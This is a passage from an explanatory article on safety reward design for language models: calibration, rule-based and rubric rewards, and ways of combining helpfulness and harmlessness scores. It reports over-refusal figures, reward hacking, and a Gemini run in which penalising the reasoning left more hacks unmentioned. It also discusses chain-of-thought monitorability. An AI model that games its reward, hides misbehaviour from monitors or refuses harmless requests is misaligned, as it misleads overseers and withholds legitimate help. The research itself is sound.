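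That probability depends on the training data. In BeaverTails, 57% of the pairs are unsafe. Suppose a scorer trained on that mixture is well calibrated to it, and a developer uses it in a product where only 1% of answers are unsafe. If the safe and unsafe answers are otherwise like those in the training data, Bayes' rule implies that answers with a score of zero will be unsafe less than 1% of the time. Blocking everything below zero would then stop many harmless answers. Zero therefore isn't necessarily the right cut-off, even though it means the same thing across prompts.

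Pointwise labels have other drawbacks. They give the same credit to a curt refusal and to an answer that declines, explains the danger and suggests something safer. They also depend on annotators agreeing on a threshold for what counts as harmful. An annotator who is strict about drugs and one who is relaxed will label many answers differently, but they may still agree on which of two answers is worse, because a personal threshold drops out of a comparison just as c(x) does. Pointwise training keeps the threshold, so the developer has to settle it beforehand, which gave Ji and colleagues so much trouble.

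Developers can use both kinds of judgement. *PKU-SafeRLHF* describes a cost model that scores harmfulness and was trained with safe and unsafe labels. The paper reports that a score of zero fell at about the point where people's grades changed from unsafe to safe.

The missing zero does little damage during training itself, at least with the algorithm that DeepSeek used. It is called group relative policy optimisation, and it scores a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each reward r into an advantage:

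advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding c(x) to every reward in the group also raises the group's mean by c(x), so c(x) cancels out of the advantage.

The same subtraction removes the fixed zero that pointwise training provides. Suppose that half of a group's answers have a safety score of 0.99 and half have 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half scored 0.95 and half 0.05. Leaving aside the other terms in DeepSeek's reward, training pushes the policy as strongly to choose between two kinds of safe answer as to choose a safe answer over an unsafe one. A safety score with a fixed zero is therefore mainly useful in a filter, rather than in this kind of training.

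### Whether to score the reasoning

A reasoning model outputs both its reasoning and a final answer, and the developer has to decide which of these to give each reward model. DeepSeek gave the helpfulness model only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with how the policy reasons. It gave the safety model both, to catch harmful content in the reasoning as well.

The safety half of this design makes sense because DeepSeek's users can read the reasoning. A policy that works out how to make an explosive and then declines to answer has already revealed the method. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone can run it without the company's filters, and any protection those users get has to come from the training.

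The counterargument is that developers also use written reasoning to find out what a model is doing. If a scorer penalises the content of that reasoning, the policy can avoid the penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it.

Google's experience with its Gemini models suggests that reward hacking can increase while the model also becomes less likely to mention it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26%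 more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it acknowledged would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a slight improvement, although the model was cheating more.

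Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the direct penalty probably caused the drop. This result is also relevant to DeepSeek's helpfulness model. Scoring only the answers could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both, but in this comparison it seems to have had little effect on what the model disclosed. The runs were small, though, and the one with the accidental penalty was not part of any production model.

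DeepSeek's safety scoring did not necessarily have the same result. Google's penalty targeted a behaviour, and the reasoning was useful as evidence of it. DeepSeek also wanted to remove some of the text itself, and if a recipe disappears from the reasoning, the user can no longer read it there. The training pressure was probably also light, because DeepSeek used its reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, and only 12,000 of the 78,000 general prompts were about harmlessness.

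A safety scorer that penalises the recipe risks also penalising reasoning that merely sounds dangerous. A policy that writes "this user may be planning a poisoning" is doing what its developers would want, but a scorer might rate the passage as unsafe. If the policy instead considers helping with the poisoning, its reasoning gives a monitor a valuable warning. In both cases, training against the score would reward the policy for writing less of this reasoning.

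Some kinds of pressure on reasoning may be much safer. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because it tended to mix Chinese and English. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance on coding problems. The reward depends on the language and not on what the model admits to, so it gives the model no obvious reason to hide anything.

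Written reasoning may become less informative whatever developers do with their scorers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two rough indicators: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Base models that predict text better also solved problems better without written reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This seems a better reason to avoid adding a penalty that also tends to make reasoning less informative than to conclude that there is less left to protect.

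If the developer hosts the model, it is probably safer to train the policy on a safety score for the final answer alone and have a separate classifier check the reasoning at run time. The system can then withhold a harmful passage without teaching the policy to disguise it, as long as the developer never uses the classifier's verdicts as a reward. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a run-time classifier, and so has more reason to accept DeepSeek's trade-off.

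The choice also limits where else a scorer can be used. DeepSeek trained its safety model to score reasoning and answer together, so a filter that passed it only the answer would be giving it input unlike its training data. Long outputs could also be a problem, because DeepSeek capped the helpfulness model's training examples at 8,192 tokens and says it trained the safety model with the same settings, while the policy could write up to 32,768. Most outputs would probably fit within the cap, since the general examples in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data averaged about 1,400 tokens. But a jailbreak that drew out very long reasoning might exceed it, and the safety model would then be scoring text longer than any it had trained on.

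## Scoring answers against written rules

A label such as "unsafe" records an annotator's verdict but not the reason for it. If a developer later changes the policy on drugs, someone has to find the affected labels and collect new ones. Developers can instead write the rules down and have a model check each answer against them.

DeepMind built an early system of this kind for Sparrow, a chat assistant that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good conversation into 23 rules. One banned threatening statements, and another banned financial advice but allowed general answers about investment. Each crowdworker received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether Sparrow had. DeepMind used these reports to train a rule model, which estimates whether a conversation breaks a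 given rule. It also trained preference models on comparisons between answers, and used both kinds of score to train Sparrow. Crowdworkers who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used a language model instead of people to make the harmlessness comparisons. For each pair of answers, the system drew one of 16 written principles at random and prompted the model to choose an answer based on it. Anthropic mixed these comparisons with human judgements of helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. The principles affect the policy only through this data and are not an input to the preference model, so changing a principle means generating new comparisons and retraining the preference model. Anthropic later used a written constitution to train classifiers that block harmful answers.

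### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that puts the rules into the reward itself. The method starts from a policy that assigns each request one of three response types. A request for bomb-making instructions calls for a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a plain statement that the assistant can't help. A request about methods of self-harm calls for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's distress. Everything else calls for compliance, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

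The researchers then broke the policy down into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, that it is judgmental toward the user, or that it includes disallowed content. A language model called the grader reads the request, the answer and one proposition, and replies yes or no. The method uses the probabilities the grader assigns to "yes" and "no", so a doubtful yes counts for less than a confident one. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when applying a whole policy at once.

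The researchers then labelled 518 answers by hand and rewrote the grader's prompts until its replies matched their labels well. Sparrow, by comparison, had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. The labelled answers don't train the grader, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the underlying model can already do. Average accuracy across the propositions was 44% for the smallest grader tested and 94% for the largest.

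The last step turns the grader's replies into a reward:

total reward = helpful-only reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpful-only reward comes from an ordinary reward model that OpenAI trained on helpfulness comparisons without any unsafe requests. Each φ is a number between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight. For a hard refusal there are 20 φ values, of which 15 are proposition probabilities and five are the probabilities that the answer belongs to each class, from ideal to disallowed. The system computes each class probability by multiplying the relevant proposition probabilities, then rescales the five results to add up to 1.

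To fit the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and an answer with the disallowed content. For every pair in which one answer should rank higher, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores a full point higher, so making the weights larger than the correct ranking requires does little to reduce it. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

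The table below works through a request from the paper, "How to create a bomb". The probabilities and helpful-only rewards are invented, and the example uses only four propositions and three classes. The class weights are 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed, which Mu and colleagues set by hand in a side experiment.

| | Brief refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
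| Short apology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| States that it can't help | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Judges the user | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| **Rule score** | 0.95 | −0.23 | −1.00 |
| Helpful-only reward | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| **Total reward** | 1.45 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

An ideal answer apologises, declines, doesn't judge the user and has no disallowed content. For the brief refusal, the product of the probabilities for these four features is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.95. After rescaling, the class probabilities are 0.97 for ideal, 0.02 for unacceptable and 0.01 for disallowed. The rule score is therefore 0.97 − 0.02/3 − 0.01, or about 0.95.

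The brief refusal gets the highest total, but the instructions still beat the lecture because the helpful-only model scores them so highly. Multiplying the class weights by ten would correct the order, with totals of about 10.0 for the refusal, −1.4 for the lecture and −8.2 for the instructions, but rule scores that large would also overwhelm the helpful-only reward. Mu and colleagues tried both settings on medium-sized models. With the tenfold weights, 98.6% of answers were free of unsafe content, but the policy refused 12.3% of harmless requests. With fitted weights, the figures were 94.5% and 6.3%.

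### The F1 of 97.1

For the main comparison, OpenAI trained three large policies and had researchers on the team judge the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

| Reward | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

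F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages (twice their product divided by their sum). It lies closer to the lower percentage, so a policy that refused everything would score zero.

The policy trained with rules therefore strikes a better balance, with an F1 of 97.1 against 91.7 for the one trained with human comparisons, but it is less safe. It gives some unsafe answers in exchange for far fewer needless refusals, and F1 weighs a percentage point of either about equally. A developer worried about serious misuse might prefer the policy with the lower F1. F1 is also a poor measure of how much safety the rules added, since the helpful-only policy, which had no safety training, scored 95.8. The gain is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, where the share of answers free of unsafe content was 69% for the helpful-only policy, 96% with rules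 and 99.8% with human comparisons. These figures come from the rules' own propositions, but two other classifiers ranked the policies in the same order.

The first version of the human baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as good answers. OpenAI added the missing refusals and retrained, and the 91.7 comes from this second version. Better data might have raised it further. A rule against refusing harmless requests avoids this problem because it applies to any such refusal the policy writes, even if no one included an example in the data.

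The rule still depends on knowing which requests are harmless. An automatic classifier assigned the response types during training, and human labellers agreed with it on only 85% of the requests it marked for compliance. For many of the remaining requests, the reward may have penalised a refusal that people wanted.

### Selecting and weighting rules

Developers can write far more rules than they can use, and some rules predict human preferences better than others. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) started with 100 safety rules and used GPT-4 to help select 10. A large language model then rated both answers in about 70,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and *PKU-SafeRLHF*, once for each rule. *ENCORE* used these ratings to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 10 heads, one per rule.

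To weight the heads, they measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on the *PKU-SafeRLHF* comparisons and −0.84 on HH-RLHF. The weight of rule k is therefore

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / (sum of the same quantity over all 10 rules)

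where Hₖ is the rule's entropy. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.65 times the weight of one with an entropy of 1.5.

On the safety part of RewardBench, the entropy-weighted model was right on 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% when all rules counted equally. Two single-score models scored 66.6% and 82.7%. The second is the fairer comparison because it started from the same pretrained reward model as the 10-headed model. Compared with it, separate rules added about 3 points, and entropy weights added another 3. Most of the gain from entropy weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On a different base model, equal weights scored 77.7%, below the better single-score model's 79.3%, while entropy weights reached 83.1%.

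The entropy finding is useful but probably doesn't hold in general. Suppose every preferred answer scores 1 under a rule and every rejected answer scores 0. The rule is always right, yet its ratings have the highest entropy possible on a two-point scale because half are 1 and half are 0. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and is useless. The correlation is also based on only 10 rules, and it may hold because the rating model spread its scores widely when a rule was hard to apply.

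Li and colleagues also tried averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy. This worked better than choosing rules at random but worse than weighting all 10. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a network to pick the relevant rules for each prompt. That makes sense for safety, since a privacy rule is barely relevant to a recipe for explosives, but it makes the choice of rules harder to inspect.

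### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly called such a checklist a rubric. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward combines the results. Some systems use one rubric for all prompts, while others have a language model write a new one for each prompt.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed rubric of 167 questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had no safety training. Harmful requests succeeded 18.7% of the time with this model, compared with 34.9% for one trained directly on preference pairs for the same number of steps. The rubric-trained model also refused only 0.67% of harmless requests, compared with 4.8%. However, it had learned to criticise and revise a draft before its final answer, which may account for part of the gain. Training on pairs for eight times as long reduced the success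 rate of harmful requests to 18.4%, but needless refusals rose to 6.5%.

The strongest recent safety result comes from work on agents. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write a rubric for each training task, covering the agent's choice of tools, the arguments it passed to them, its final response, and its helpfulness. Code checks nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Only checking whether the agent refused requires a judge model.

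Training Qwen3-8B with this reward cut its average rate of unsafe behavior on four agent tests from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, based on whether the agent refused and which tools it called, cut the rate to 24.2%, and using a guard classifier's verdict as the reward cut it to 26.0%. All three lowered the agent's score on ordinary tool use from 83.7% to around 80%. In one test case, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the agents trained by other methods deleted files, while the one trained on rubrics asked for confirmation.

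The advantage was much smaller on the larger Qwen3-14B, where the rubric gave 24.8% and the simpler reward 26.4%. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the rubric lowered the average from 37.1% to 28.2%, while training with either of the other rewards left the agent producing repetitive text or unable to call tools. More detailed criteria seem to make training more stable, but the results from these three models don't support a precise estimate of the safety gain.

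Not every criterion improves safety. When Loye and colleagues removed the criteria for the final response, the safety score fell by 12 points. Removing the criteria for tool arguments raised the safety score by 6 points but lowered the tool-use score by 4.

### Changing and inspecting the policy

Written rules are usually quicker to change than a trained reward model. The developer edits a proposition, checks the grader on some labelled answers and refits the weights. Changing the policy behind a trained reward model may require new annotator instructions, new comparisons and another training run before anyone can tell whether the change worked. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as a main advantage of the method, which the company says it has used since the launch of GPT-4. Rules can also correct an existing reward model. Adding them to the overcautious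 one trained on human comparisons cut needless refusals by 16 points in medium-sized models.

The policy still has to train against the new reward before its answers change. A judge that checks answers at run time would apply an edited rule immediately, which is a good reason to keep the rules in a separate component. Some changes require more than an edit. OpenAI later introduced a reward for giving the safest useful answer instead of a flat refusal, and a proposition such as "states that it can't help" would penalise many of the answers this reward favours.

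Rules also make it easier to see what a reward favours. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. They had Google's Gemma 3 rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted a weight for each criterion to predict those rankings. The weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, although the constitution discourages it. An ordinary reward model would have spread this preference across millions of parameters, but here the researchers could see it and change it to a penalty. After the change, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

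A readable weight does not explain why the judge rated a particular answer as sycophantic. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on the highest-scoring answers from fixed sets of candidates. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can arrive at new answers that the judge scores wrongly, so the weights might control its behavior less well.

### Running cost

A reward model needs one pass through a network for each answer, while a rubric can need one for each question about each answer. Dineen and colleagues calculate the judge calls per training update by multiplying the numbers of questions, answers per prompt and prompts. Their run used 167 questions, 5 answers per prompt and 16 prompts, which makes 13,360 calls per update, compared with 80 passes for a reward model.

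Smaller graders tend to make more mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the reward built on the smallest grader ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, compared with 1.5% for the largest grader. Policies trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests.

There are two ways to reduce the computation needed. Loye and colleagues used program code where they could, which works well for tool calls but poorly for judging tone or danger. Li and colleagues used the large judge only to rate the training data, and their 10-headed model then produced all 10 scores in a single pass. But that model has to be retrained when a rule changes, which removes much of the speed advantage.

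### Cases that no rule foresaw

Glaese and colleagues warned that Sparrow's 23 rules were not comprehensive, and longer lists have the same problem. OpenAI's example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. If a user asks for help finding a stranger's home address from their photographs, an answer might fall outside all four areas. The rule score would then include no penalty, and the helpful-only reward would be highest for the most useful answer. A trained harmlessness model might still penalise the answer because it resembles other invasions of privacy, though its scores are also unreliable on unfamiliar text.

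In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how badly an incomplete rubric can mislead training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger judges check its answers. Some of the damage came from grader errors. When a weak grader supplied the medical reward, the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

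But a strong grader could not make up for missing criteria. Judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. Safety rules often prohibit content, so they may be less skewed towards rewarding additions, but when they reward an apology or a disclaimer, a model can easily add one.

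*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that randomly leaving out criteria during training makes a rubric harder to exploit, and that dropping 30% to 50% at each step worked best. Dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Adding one after a failure helps, but it can cause new problems. *AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for revising rubrics during training, gives the example of a policy that earned safety points by refusing ordinary medical questions. An earlier penalty on all refusals had reduced these refusals but led to overly direct answers about risky drug doses. The proposed fix penalised a refusal only if the question was clearly harmless and the answer offered no next step.

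A broader principle can cover more cases but leaves more to the judge's discretion. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared a preference model trained against a list of specific traits with models trained on more general aims. The trait model did significantly better on tests of those traits. This is a reason to use specific rules for harms a developer can name, and a general harmlessness score to catch some of the others. The general score can come from either a broad principle or a trained reward model.

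## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores into one training signal

A policy trains on one number per answer, so a developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores must combine them. The choice of rule can matter as much as the quality of the scorers, because different rules applied to the same scores can favour very different answers.

Suppose a user asks how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The question is dual-use: the same information could be used for a fireworks display or a bomb. The policy writes three answers. Answer A gives full specifications for the firing circuit. Answer B explains the safety standards and which data sheets to request from the manufacturer, but gives no figures. Answer C is a one-line refusal. The table shows invented scores for helpfulness and then safety, both from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

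| Rule | A (0.9, 0.2) | B (0.6, 0.9) | C (0.1, 1.0) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | B |
| Average with triple weight on helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.33 | A |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.10 | B |
| Safety of at least 0.95, then helpfulness | excluded | excluded | 0.10 | C |
| Safety of at least 0.15, then helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |

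### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety

With these scores, A wins if w is above 0.70, C wins if w is below about 0.17, and B wins in between. The weight sets how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. At equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, whether safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Extra helpfulness still raises the combined score no matter how harmful the response is.

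*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reward for training an agent. The reward added points for a correct answer and for grounding, and subtracted points for cost and redundant steps. It scored each part independently, so the agent earned grounding points even when its answer was wrong. Similarly, answer A keeps all its helpfulness points however dangerous it is.

The weights also mean little unless the two scales are comparable. If the helpfulness scorer returned 9, 6 and 1 for the same answers, A would have the highest total under equal weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends normalising each score within the group of answers to a prompt before adding them. That gives totals of about −0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.5 for C on either helpfulness scale. But normalising also enlarges trivial differences, as it does in DeepSeek's algorithm.

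Finding good weights takes trial and error. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about assistants that handle images and text, used one weight for safety and another for a penalty on over-refusal. When the two weights were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final version gives safety a much larger weight.

Reweighting may not be enough, however. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analysed training on a main reward plus an auxiliary one, using the group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used. The largest auxiliary weight that kept the main reward dominant differed between prompts, and on some, even a thousandth of the main reward's weight could be too much. Lower weights delayed the auxiliary reward from dominating but did not prevent it. The result may not carry over exactly, because helpfulness and harmlessness are both main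 goals, but it gives reason to doubt that one global weight can suit every prompt.

### Llama 2's gate and DeepSeek's routing

Meta used a gate to combine the helpfulness and safety scores for its 2023 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a single reward model would have to learn both which answer is better and which prompts are adversarial, so training one model per goal makes each task easier. About 10% of the safety model's data still concerned helpfulness, because this improved its accuracy when both answers were safe. The helpfulness model also trained on some safety comparisons.

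On Meta's safety test, the safety model was only slightly more accurate than the helpfulness model, picking the preferred answer 64.5% of the time compared with 62.8%. On the helpfulness test, the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Many of the pairs in these tests were near-ties. On safety pairs where annotators had rated one answer significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

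Meta combined the scores as follows:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. If the pyrotechnics question has no tag, all three answers have safety scores above 0.15, so they are ranked by helpfulness and A comes first. If it has a tag, only safety counts and C comes first. B comes second both times. The tag therefore determines which of the two extremes the policy learns, even though a partial answer is probably best for this question.

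On the safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. The misses matter mostly for untagged prompts, where an unsafe answer that the threshold misses receives its full helpfulness score. Untagged prompts also differ from the prompts in the safety test set, so the error rates on them could be quite different.

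The formula can also reward a dangerous answer more than a plain refusal, because an answer that fails the gate receives its safety score as its reward. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.14 would earn 0.14, which is less than B earns but more than the 0.10 that the refusal C would earn. Giving every answer that fails the gate the same very low reward would avoid this.

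Before training on the combined score, Meta converted it to log-odds and rescaled it, a step called whitening, to keep training stable and the reward in proportion to the drift penalty. Neither step changes the order of the answers. But the gate depends on a score of 0.15 meaning about the same thing on every prompt, which pairwise training doesn't guarantee. Meta compared its reward models' scores with ratings from three annotators on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. This is stronger evidence about the average prompt than about unusual ones.

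*DeepSeek-R1* describes an even simpler rule. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scored its answers. This avoids comparing the two scales within a prompt, which is an advantage if nobody knows how they relate. But the pyrotechnics question again leads to A or C, depending on its dataset, and no threshold catches a dangerous answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set.

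Routing also doesn't separate the effects of the two rewards, because both change the same policy. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a run that rewarded safe reasoning and safe answers on harmful prompts, and helpfulness on harmless ones. The answers became safe early, but the harmfulness of the reasoning was harder to reduce and kept dominating the updates. Both kinds of prompt shared one limit on drift from the starting model, and over-refusal on the harmless prompts got worse.

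### Making a sum mean "good on both"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept the sum but transformed each score before adding it. For each goal, the developer chooses a reference answer that is just good enough. The transformed score is

u = ln σ(r(answer) − r(reference)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ of the difference is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. If "good" means better than the reference, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding two logarithms multiplies the probabilities:

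u(helpful) + u(harmless) = ln( P(good on helpfulness) × P(good on harmlessness) )

The product of the two scores is the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, provided the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer. They may not be, since an annotator who thinks the circuit in answer A would never work might call the answer unhelpful and harmless, while one who thinks it would work might call it helpful and harmful.

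If the three answers' scores are these probabilities, the totals are −1.71 for A, −0.62 for B and −2.30 for C, so B wins and the order is the same as for the plain product. Without the transformation, the developer would be adding log-odds, which are raw Bradley-Terry scores minus the reference score. B's total would be 2.60. C's would be 2.40 if its probability of being harmless were 0.99, but 4.71 if it were 0.999, so the winner would depend on a distinction that no reward model is likely to make reliably. With the transformation, raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 to C's total.

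This also reduces the incentive for reward hacking, since a policy gains almost nothing by raising an already high score and much more by improving a poor one. Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary constant from pairwise scores. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that reference they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and estimated a high percentile of their scores. Raising a goal's reference makes that goal harder to satisfy and so gives it more influence, much as a larger weight would.

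They trained a small PaLM 2 model using reward models fitted to the two halves of HH-RLHF. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used to train the policy, scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best of nine weighted sums, at every level of drift from the starting model. The transformed sum also did better when they used the scores only to choose the best of several samples, so the benefit does not depend on the training algorithm. When they trained on a single goal, the transformation made the policy less likely to adopt habits that the reward models overrated, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to see a therapist. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own.

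The measure of success, scoring above the median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, favors the method because it is close to what the transformed sum rewards. More importantly, the runs that combined the two goals used prompts only from the helpfulness data. They show that the method can balance the two scores on mostly ordinary requests, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a determined attempt to get dangerous instructions.

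### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that multiplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They wanted to address a weakness of training a model to choose between complying and refusing. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound at a distance. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for exactly the same information read slightly more like a plot.

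The new reward depends on what the answer contains, and much less on what the user seems to intend:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline answer. Helpfulness also gets a single score from 0 to 1, which is high if the answer is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's wider interests when the request itself is not allowed, for example by explaining the refusal and suggesting a safer alternative.

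Indirect helpfulness changes what a policy learns from requests it has to refuse. Answer C scores 0.10 because it is safe but useless. If it also explained the danger and pointed the user to a licensed professional, its helpfulness might rise to 0.5, which would raise its reward to 0.50, almost level with B. Under the weighted propositions in Rule Based Rewards, the ideal answer to such requests was instead a brief refusal.

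Multiplication also directs training toward whichever score is weaker. For answer A, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds only 0.02. For C, only helpfulness can still improve. The drawback is that one wrong score can reduce the whole reward to zero. This would happen if the safety grader mistakenly gave B a zero, whereas an equal-weighted average would still give B 0.30. *FACES* (2026), which trains models for emotional support conversations, avoids multiplying all its scores for this reason. It first combines the scores for how well the model understands the user into one. The total reward can then be no higher than the lowest of three scores: that combined score, the score for the choice of support strategy, and the score for the response itself.

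OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. An answer with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a safety of 0.6 would earn 0.60 and beat B. Only a safety score of zero rules an answer out completely, so the method's strictness depends on which violations the grader scores at or near zero.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy that the grader applies. The old version required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new one prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a working procedure. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to hurt someone. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples of direct answers, high-level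 answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that redirect the user.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models were trained similarly to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Each model wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

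| User's intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | slightly higher | higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher | higher |
| Malicious | similar | over 1 point higher | 10 points higher | much higher |

The dual-use result is the most important, because the controlled pair rules out most other explanations for it. The safety gain on malicious prompts appeared only in the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, so it may come from GPT-5's greater ability or other changes. In the controlled pair, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mild.

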